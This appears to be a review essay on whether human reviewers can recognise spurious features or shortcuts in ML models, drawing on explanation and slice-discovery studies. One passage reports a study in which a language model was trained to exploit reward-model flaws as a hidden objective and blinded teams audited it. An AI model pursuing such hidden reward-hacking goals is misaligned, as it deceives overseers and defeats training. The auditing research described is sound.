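# Can experts judge spurious features they could not have predicted?

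## Predicting a shortcut and judging one that is shown

In machine learning, a spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A core feature is a property that the task ought to depend on. The standard example is Waterbirds, a collection of photographs that a model must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, and the background is spurious. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can score well by relying on the background. Such a model may then classify a landbird photographed beside a lake as a waterbird.

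Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that in the same example, the background would be core and the plumage spurious if a developer wanted to sort the birds by habitat. The survey calls a spurious feature a "shortcut" only if a model uses it. Many papers are less strict and use both terms whether or not a model uses the feature.

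A developer can ask an expert to name possible shortcuts before the expert sees any evidence from the model. Anticipating shortcuts in this way is hard. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a pneumonia detector, trained on chest X-rays from three American hospitals, that had learned to find a metal token technicians lay on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Few radiologists would think to name the token as a possible shortcut.

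Recognizing a shortcut requires less than predicting one. The model or a tool presents a candidate, which may be a group of errors, an internal feature, a rule, a heatmap or an altered image, and a reviewer judges whether it is spurious. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, give an example with photographs of good and bad lemons. They trained a network that compresses each image into ten numbers and redraws the image from them, picked out the numbers that differed most between the classes, and varied them one at a time. As one number changed, the redrawn lemon went from close-up to distant, and close-ups were associated with bad lemons. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this shortcut before, yet anyone who sees the row of redrawn images can understand it. How often reviewers judge such candidates correctly is a separate,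 empirical question, and the paper's main text gives no error rate for them.

### Why somebody has to judge

Core features often predict the label no better than spurious ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that spurious features alone separated the labels about as well as core features alone, and sometimes better, on datasets that included film and emotional speech. A good score on held-out data doesn't show that a feature is core either. A proof in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) implies that relying on a spurious feature can improve accuracy on data that resemble the training set.

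In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built the extreme case from professional biographies. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier that used gender would fit the labels as well as one that used profession. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this underspecification, the general term for cases where several features, such as colour, shape and scale, each allow perfect accuracy on the training set and nothing in that set determines which one the model should use.

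More data of the same kind may not help either. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y. The records are pooled in equal numbers from two environments, such as two hospitals.

- In one account X₁ is the cause. Y matches X₁ with probability 0.75, and X₂ is a by-product that matches Y with probability 0.8 in one hospital and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average.
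- In the rival account X₂ is the cause. Y matches X₂ with probability 0.85, and X₁ is a by-product that matches Y with probability 0.8 in one hospital and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average.

X₁, X₂ and Y all agree with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 under both accounts, and the probabilities of every other combination also match. Someone who has only the pooled records therefore cannot tell which feature to trust, however many records there are. According to a theorem in the same paper, any data that such a process generates could also come from another process with different causal features.

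The researchers then tested it on coloured handwritten digits. The label followed the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other, and at test time the other feature mostly indicated the wrong label. A method that guesses the environments scored 67.2% when shape was the intended feature and 17.8% when colour was. Its built-in bias towards shape happened to suit the first version. A method that received the true environments scored 66.4% on the shape version and 84.7% on the colour version.

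So the tie-breaker has to come from outside the training data. It can be a record of which hospital each example came from, a few extra labels, or a judge. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), for example, learns several possible meanings of the training labels and uses a small number of newly labelled examples to choose among them. Müller and colleagues argued in 2023 that the judge must be human, because models learn from statistics and have little knowledge of the world beyond their dataset. The judge still needs outside knowledge but no longer has to be human, since a language model now has a good deal of that knowledge and can judge too.

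### Four steps in a verdict

Between looking at a candidate and repairing a model, a reviewer takes four steps, and any of them can fail while the others succeed.

The first step is *reading*, which means identifying what the candidate shows. For the lemons, the right answer is "distance from the camera", though a reviewer might see "size of the lemon". Some candidates have no single right reading. In the COVID-19 X-rays that Müller and colleagues examined, one dimension changed both the patient's position in the frame and the look of the lungs, so it combined a spurious feature with a core one.

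The second step is to judge *relevance* to the task, and these judgments depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the first user studies for *Salient ImageNet* (2021), the instructions to crowd workers defined a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers therefore marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog with its legs out of view is still a dog. Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. Bell and Wang's survey found four standards in use: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. The metal token is arguably spurious by all four, but other features are spurious by only some of them. For example, brightness at night predicts the tide because the moon drives both. The link is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a forecaster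 could still find it useful.

An irrelevant feature may do no damage, so the reviewer also has to infer *reliance*, which means judging whether the model uses the feature and fails because of it. An example in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that irrelevance and reliance are separate questions. Even digits in the training images carry a white patch in the bottom left corner, and odd digits carry one in the bottom right. At test time the patches are placed at random. A network that is insensitive to location is unaffected, while an ordinary multilayer network learns the patch's position and performs poorly. The patch is equally irrelevant for both networks, so a reviewer cannot tell from the patch alone which one will fail.

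The last step is *acting* on the verdict, by deleting the feature, editing the data, retraining, or keeping the model out of use. Even when the verdict is correct, removing a shortcut can turn correct answers into errors for some groups of inputs. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this in a simplified linear model with several shortcuts, where the removed shortcut had been helping to offset another that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Accuracy on the worst-off group does not fall in that model, so removing the shortcut may still be worthwhile.

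### Slices, sparse autoencoders and ablation

A slice is a group of examples, ideally sharing one describable property, on which a model makes many errors. Landbirds over water would be a slice in the Waterbirds dataset. Slicing algorithms look for such groups without being given a description, typically by grouping misclassified examples that lie close together in the model's internal representation. The output is a set of images or texts, and the reviewer has to work out what they have in common. Researchers have since tested people's ability to do this.

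At any layer, a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, x, whose individual entries rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list as x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε, where each v is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly the current input activates that direction, b is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large total activation, which leaves most of the f's at zero. The few active directions are the features. To find out what a feature responds to, people read the texts that activate it most strongly and write a short description called the feature label, such as "female-associated words".

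Ablation means setting an internal feature to zero, or to its average over many inputs, so that the model can no longer use it. Using the average keeps the feature's usual level and removes only its variation between inputs. If the model's answers change, it was using the feature. Ablation can therefore test the model in the reliance step and repair it in the acting step. SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, ablates SAE features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Ablation cannot replace the relevance step, because ablating a core feature also changes the answers.

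### Why recognizing may be easier, and why it may not

To predict a shortcut, an expert has to search through everything that might correlate with a label, including the habits of technicians and the zoom settings of photographers, but judging one that is shown requires no such search. Müller and colleagues concluded that a judge needs to inspect only the three most predictive dimensions of each dataset, out of 10 or 32. This is much less work for an expert who knows what matters in the field but not how the data was assembled.

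People may be able to find a plausible reason for almost anything they are shown, which could lead reviewers to accept spurious features they would never have predicted. A reviewer might decide that camera distance matters in grading lemons because close-ups reveal blemishes. A physician might accept a patient's position in an X-ray as a clinical sign, reasoning that the sickest patients are X-rayed lying down.

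Language models can state the objection to a flawed research plan and still choose that plan when the order of the options is reversed. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published papers, planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each, and asked models to pick the sounder of the two. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the 1,858 pairs. When it was right in only one order, its written reasoning had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. One model called an exclusion of data a red flag, then praised the same exclusion as the solution when the proposals were swapped. These results are about machines comparing research plans and don't establish that a radiologist would reverse herself in the same way, but they give a reason to test it.

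### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A reviewer can miss a spurious candidate by judging it legitimate, or raise a false alarm by judging a legitimate one spurious. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of spurious candidates and wrongly condemns 10% of legitimate ones. The reliability of this reviewer's verdicts depends heavily on what share of the candidates on the list are spurious.

| | 1,000 candidates, 50 spurious | 67 candidates, 55 spurious |
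|---|---|---|
| Spurious and condemned | 40 | 44 |
| Spurious and passed (misses) | 10 | 11 |
| Legitimate and condemned (false alarms) | 95 | about 1 |
| Share of condemned that are spurious | 30% | 97% |
| Share of passed that are spurious | 1% | 50% |

The second column uses counts from Marks and colleagues, who judged 55 of 67 features in one classifier irrelevant, on the assumption that those judgements are correct. On that list, the features the reviewer rejects are nearly all spurious, but so are half of those the reviewer accepts. On the long list, most of the features the reviewer rejects are not spurious. Prevalence varies similarly in radiology. Cancer may be present on 0.5% of images in a breast-screening programme, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, and is much more common among images that a first reader has already found suspicious.

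The 80% and 10% rates can also vary for the same person. Signal detection theory splits performance into sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A positive criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to condemn a feature. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.2.

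Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had novices and medical professionals decide whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, a possible sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half the images at first and a fifth later. With feedback after every answer, both groups became more reluctant to answer "blast" once blasts were rare, though the experts less so than the novices. Without feedback, there was little or no such effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite visual-search studies in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. If the reviewer in the table kept the same sensitivity but moved to a criterion of 0.9, which some of the novices reached, the hit rate would drop to 56% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. On the long list, about half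 the candidates the reviewer flagged as spurious would then actually be spurious, and the reviewer would miss 22 of the 50 shortcuts.

People who review shortcuts seldom get feedback, because nobody knows the answers, and they work with a vaguer category than "leukaemic cell". The drift can reverse for vague categories. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people without feedback counted more things as "blue" or "unethical" when clear cases became rare. None of these experiments used spurious features, so the direction of any drift in judging them is a guess.

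### What a fair test needs

The reviewer must not know which spurious feature is present, because someone who already knows that gender is the problem only has to match candidates to a description.

The list must also include legitimate candidates. On the list of 67, a reviewer who calls every candidate spurious without reading any gets 55 right, or 82%, the same overall accuracy as the careful reviewer in the table. Real tools supply such candidates anyway. The candidate list from *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches text data for shortcuts, may still contain coincidences and patterns that belong to the definition of the label, even after duplicates are removed.

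The test also needs a known right answer for each candidate. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, asked a law professor and a law PhD candidate whether each of 30 three-word phrases from employment-tribunal texts, phrases like "respondents failed to", gave away the outcome of the case. The two agreed on 73% of the phrases, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. There is no way to establish who was wrong on the rest. Planting the shortcut solves this problem but makes the test somewhat less realistic. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) validates an audit this way, using planted tokens, legitimate controls and blind labelling. The audit flagged none of 112 legitimate criteria. Its statistical tests caught only 6 of 68 nuisance criteria, leaving the rest to blind judgement of what each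 criterion measures.

Finally, the experimenter should record the reviewer's own predictions before showing the first candidate shortcut, because it is too late to ask for them afterward. If the reviewer had already listed a shortcut, recognizing it gives no evidence that people can recognize shortcuts they failed to predict.

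## Reviewers who are told what to look for and reviewers who are not

Researchers still cite a small experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) as evidence that explanations expose shortcuts. The paper introduced a method called LIME. To explain a model's answer about a photograph, LIME hides parts of the picture, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple linear model to those changes. It then marks the regions that contributed most to the answer.

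### Huskies, wolves and snow

The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The reviewers were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

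| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had named snow from the classifier's answers alone, although they also suggested other patterns. After the explanations, two students still failed to name snow and three still trusted the classifier. At least one student must therefore have correctly named snow but then mistakenly trusted the classifier.

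The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. The count might have risen just because the students looked at the same pictures again after being asked how the classifier works. *Two4Two* (2021) similarly criticizes many studies of this kind, including this one, for showing that a method is feasible without comparing it to a simple alternative. The students judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment could not reveal false alarms. Snow is also an easy shortcut to recognize, because one word describes it and both of the classifier's errors pointed to it.

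Another experiment in the same paper did include a sounder model. Two text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and one relied on clues such as header information and authors' names. It was more accurate than the other, a cleaned-up version, on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about religion (57.3% to 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that would work better. But they knew they had to choose between two models, whereas someone auditing a single model has nothing to compare it with.

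LIME may also wrongly estimate how much the snow mattered in a given husky picture. It can hide a region by painting it in its average colour, and *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that a patch of snow painted this way still looks like snow. The 60 extra photographs are better evidence that the classifier relied on snow, but the students never saw that evidence.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reran the test with 242 crowd workers and added the missing comparison groups. Most participants saw heatmaps from one of six methods. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the model. In each of three rounds, everyone studied examples and then predicted the model's answers to new pictures without heatmaps. The model was wrong on half the pictures, so participants could not predict its answers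 just by telling wolves from huskies.

By the third round, the group without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly and the group with irrelevant maps 61.4%. The group that saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the best of the six methods, reached 84.1%. Extra practice or attention cannot explain that gap. But when the researchers used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large general collection, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influence the model, but not what it is about those parts that matters. If both kinds of fox have similar ears, knowing that the model relies on the ears does little to help a person predict its answer.

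### Planted tags, stripes and blur

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the shortcut and chose pictures that contained it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the person using the explanations doesn't know what to look for. They planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. A hospital tag and vertical stripes were visible, while a blurred background was so slight that the researchers call it non-visible. Each signal went with a single class. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty carried the hospital tag.

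To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the signal's class. A "spurious" model switched more than 85% of the time, while a "normal" model switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They tested three types of explanation:

- *Feature attribution* produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter most. They tried four versions.
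- *Concept activation* measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to a concept. The user has to choose the concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and supply example images of it. The version they tested is called TCAV.
- *Training point ranking* lists the training images that most influence the model's error on a given test image.

The "known spurious signal" measure compares a spurious model's heatmap for an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. The "cause for concern" measure compares heatmaps from a spurious model and a normal one on images without the signal. If the two look the same, the user can't tell from them that the model is spurious. A third measure, for false alarms, makes the same comparison on images that contain the signal. If those heatmaps look alike, the normal model will also seem to rely on the signal. The researchers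 scored visual similarity on a scale where two unrelated images score near 0, and treated 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Hand X-rays, range across four heatmap methods | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal (higher is better) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

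Heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well but hardly highlighted the blur, even though the models relied on both. Heatmaps from normal models also resembled those from models that relied on spurious features, so a heatmap could highlight a tag that the model ignored.

The "cause for concern" scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the presence of an unknown signal. But three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so the heatmaps from the two models did differ. That difference would be of little use to an engineer, because she has no normal model for comparison and a heatmap of an untagged hand cannot show a tag.

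The other two explanation types depend even more on the user's own guess. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking could reveal the tag to someone who chose a tagged test image and noticed how many of the top-ranked training images were also tagged.

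A tool that finds concepts automatically might avoid this problem, but a reviewer can recognize a shortcut only if the tool presents it as a candidate. The researchers examined one such tool, ACE, which cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### The same reviewers, warned and unwarned

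The paper also reports a user study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Some participants, chosen at random, were told about possible spurious signals, and the others were not. Every participant looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The paper gives median ratings but not the number of people in each group.

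| Median recommendation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that blinded participants did not clearly reject a spurious model with any of the explanations, and that participants who knew about the signals rejected one only with TCAV, where the median fell to 2.

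The medians suggest two qualifications. First, explanations had some effect on blinded participants, who gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 when they saw only its predictions. With heatmaps and TCAV, they also rated the normal model one point higher than the spurious one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

Second, the warning didn't widen that gap. With TCAV, the participants who had been warned rated *both* models one point lower, and with heatmaps the medians didn't change. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change of criterion, in which the warning made people more inclined to rate any model poorly but no better at identifying the bad one. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

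The rating also combines whether participants recognized the signal with whether they decided to act on it. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Someone who gave a spurious dog classifier a 3 may have missed the signal, or may have seen it and not minded much. Asking participants directly which features the model used would have distinguished the two.

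More recent work suggests a warning could be harmful when reviewers rely on heatmaps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. In one version the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. The models trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

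All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in every case, even for models trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap marked that area, while whether the model had been able to learn the watermark as a shortcut explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the model at all.

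A reviewer who expects a watermark will therefore find it highlighted whether or not the model uses it. Clinicians who look at heatmaps of X-rays face the same ambiguity. The participants in the 2022 study did not obviously make this mistake, since those who had been warned and saw heatmaps still gave the normal model a 4. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including a well-known case in which a heatmap seemed to show that a classifier recognized horses by a photographer's watermark.

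### Blinded teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gave blinded investigators much more freedom. The researchers first taught a language model about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The language model learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. This goal applies across many tasks, so it is broader than a spurious feature of an input.

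Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and tried to explain its cause. They knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not. Because only one team had such limited access, we can't tell how much of its failure was due to that limit.

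The successful teams' techniques included examining SAE features, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and analysing the training data. The teams chose their own tools, so the exercise was not a controlled test of how much the SAE features helped. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that SAEs are promising when the spurious features are simple but often fail on data unlike the training set.

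The teams formed suspicions, decided which prompts, features and documents to examine, and followed leads from one kind of evidence to another. SHIFT instead gives reviewers a list of features and asks for a verdict on each. The teams' success is therefore mainly evidence that guided search works, though they also had to recognise when a document or feature explained the model's behaviour.

Some of the clues were unusually explicit. The training data included documents describing the flaws in reward models, which the researchers had used to teach the model about them. A hospital's X-ray archive contains no document explaining that a metal token reveals where an image was taken. The teams also knew to look for something worrying, which the blinded participants of 2022 had not been told. The result shows that people can find a fault without knowing in advance what it is, if they have good access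 and reason to search. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer would recognize an unexpected shortcut in a list of candidates.

### Would better explanations close the gap?

One reply to the 2022 results is that they reflect poor explanations and are weak evidence about people's ability to recognize shortcuts. On this view, a reviewer who saw a clear description of what the model uses would not need a warning.

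Sixt and colleagues tested part of this idea with two kinds of cartoon animal that differ in leg position. Their model relied on leg position but also on the animals' colour and, less so, the shape of their blocks. It hardly used background or posture. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept the answers of 192. Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model, so they knew the candidates but not which ones mattered.

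One group saw pictures sorted by the model's output, with no further explanation, and got 81% of the judgements right. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to push the model towards another answer, and got 85% right, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third group saw highlighted regions showing concepts that an algorithm had found, and got 32% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many people in that group expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the regions often covered the whole animal.

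Counterfactuals did help with the harder shortcut. With them, 82% of people correctly judged colour relevant, compared with 59% with the sorted pictures. But false alarms about the background rose from 4% to 21%, because altering the pictures also slightly changed the background's colour. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that a counterfactual should ideally change only one concept, and this result shows why. Some people also saw blue animals of both kinds and wrongly concluded that colour could not matter, although a shortcut only has to be right more often than chance. Cleaner pictures might not prevent this mistake.

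Clearer displays have produced small gains in more recent work. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts and found that people who understood a biased model better also trusted it less. Stating explicitly how much each feature counted improved their detection of bias by 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a random person who saw the explicit version would outscore a random person who didn't about 56% of the time. But the survey asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", so participants could tell from the question what to look for. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers read reports on classifiers trained with and without gender bias, which is a useful control, but the instructions also mentioned bias, asking them to rate how well each report reflected its presence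 or absence.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports an experiment with 83 crowd workers that tested whether extra explanation can also mislead. The participants reviewed eight people about to take the American bar exam and saw a model's prediction for each. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass.

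One group of 28 saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group of 27 also saw accuracy statistics. A third group of 28 saw all of this, plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. Everything in the displays was true, but none of it showed which features the model used.

The people who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other two groups. When asked to write about the model's performance and fairness, only 12 of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully described the model's rule. The study shows that adding accurate detail can make a glaring shortcut harder to recognize, but it does not refute the case for better explanations, because Correll and colleagues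 made the extra information unhelpful on purpose.

Other researchers have tried to make the candidates easier to read. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in speech recordings so that a model would use them to identify emotions. The explanations located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The paper claims that such explanations would expose the problem to someone who didn't know about it, but the score measures only whether the explanation points to the right moment. The person would still have to choose a recording with a cough and decide that the cough was a shortcut. A model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, so a highlighted cough could be a false alarm.

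*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) goes further by describing the candidates in words. Its method extracts the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions, has several audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to identify recurring concepts. A person then reviews a list of named sounds. This addresses the complaint that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. The reviewer doesn't have to guess the shortcut first, but has to trust that the descriptions are accurate.

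A direct test can show whether a model relies on a feature, which words alone cannot. The text tool *UNMASK* screens each candidate feature using training examples that contain it but whose correct label isn't the one it usually goes with. Suppose the candidate is a director's name that tends to appear in positive film reviews. The tool checks whether the model mislabels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain the name, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer reliance from a picture. Like ablation, the test leaves someone else to judge whether the feature is relevant. A core feature such as the word "delightful" could also pass, because a sarcastic review will fool a model that relies on that word.

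## Describing the groups of errors that a slicing algorithm returns

A reviewer who describes a slice also makes a prediction about the model. Someone who writes "broccoli on pizza" expects the model to miss broccoli on other pizzas too, and testing the model on new photographs can show whether it does.

### How the algorithms form groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present an algorithm that works in three steps.

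1. *Embed.* Domino turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, a separate model trained to place pictures near their captions.
2. *Slice.* Domino assumes that every example belongs to one of several groups. Each group has a typical appearance, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of model predictions. It returns the groups whose predictions differ most from their labels, with the most typical members of each group first.
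3. *Describe.* Domino takes a group's average embedding, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the result from a list of thousands.

For the second step, let zᵢ be the embedding of example i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. Domino chooses the groups, numbered j, that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

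With γ = 0, the grouping depends only on what the images look like. With a larger γ, Domino gives more weight to whether examples share a label and a prediction, so a group may consist almost entirely of one kind of error.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which carries out the first two steps differently and leaves the description to a person. PlaneSpot takes each image's embedding from the last hidden layer of the model under review, reduces it to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the images. It then ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours large groups.

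The choice of embedding affects which shortcuts can appear in the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to remove nuisance details from a network's embeddings, so clustering the embeddings may fail to separate images by those details. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a classifier's own embeddings generally worked less well than CLIP's. The difference was much smaller when a shortcut had caused the errors, probably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it.

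Domino was tested on 1,235 problems, each with one group where the model was already known to do badly. It recovered that group in 36% of them. For everyday photographs, its first-choice phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on what had caused the errors. When a shortcut caused the errors in everyday photographs, Domino's clustering did worse than simply sorting the examples by true label and predicted label. In Waterbirds, this sorting would put every landbird that the model classified as a waterbird into one group, and most of those birds would be standing in front of water.

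These scores don't measure how well a reviewer understands a slice. More recent methods are often scored the same way. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, takes the ten images that most clearly belong to a discovered slice and counts how many come from a known slice. Even if all ten do, a reviewer could still be unsure or wrong about what the images share.

### Fifteen students and sixty slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people describe slices, without using Domino's automatic descriptions. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no errors in it. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photographs of each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and took each algorithm's top four slices per object. For comparison, they made four more slices per object from randomly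 chosen photographs in which the model had missed the object, for a total of 60 slices.

The reviewers were 15 computer-science students with graduate courses or work experience in machine learning or a related field. They were not domain experts, but recognizing something like a giraffe takes little expertise. Each student described 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, which gave the researchers 180 descriptions, three for each slice.

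Before describing any slices for an object, a student saw 40 random photographs of it and the model's overall accuracy. For each slice, the student then saw the top 20 images, with red borders around the model's misses. The student described one group on which the model did poorly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

The researchers judged each description by its performance gap:

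Gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on the images that match the description

A description counted as correct if the model's detection rate on the images it described was more than 20 percentage points below the model's overall rate for that object. For example, if the model detects 83% of all giraffes, "giraffes with zebras" is correct only if the model detects fewer than 63% of the giraffes photographed with zebras.

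Nobody had labelled every photograph for every description, so the researchers had to estimate the gap. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, inspected the top 80 without knowing which ones the model had missed, and kept up to 40 that matched. For the object as a whole, they used the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They excluded 44 descriptions with fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136.

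Of those 136 descriptions, 70 were correct, or 51%. The researchers also repeated the calculation with two other ways of estimating the gap.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, main method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Correct, with a stricter search for matching images | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |
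| Images fitting the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 | |

Domino did significantly better than random errors under all three methods. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant under any of them at the 20-point threshold.

The overall share of correct descriptions is much less certain than the ranking. The main method compares each description with 100 unusually clear photographs of the object. The model found the broccoli in 88% of those but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, so a description that retrieved ordinary pictures of broccoli could show a gap of 30 percentage points and count as correct. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because CLIP also tends to retrieve clear views when it searches for a description. The two biases should therefore partly cancel, though nobody knows how fully. A cautious reading is that between a third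 and two thirds of the descriptions were correct.

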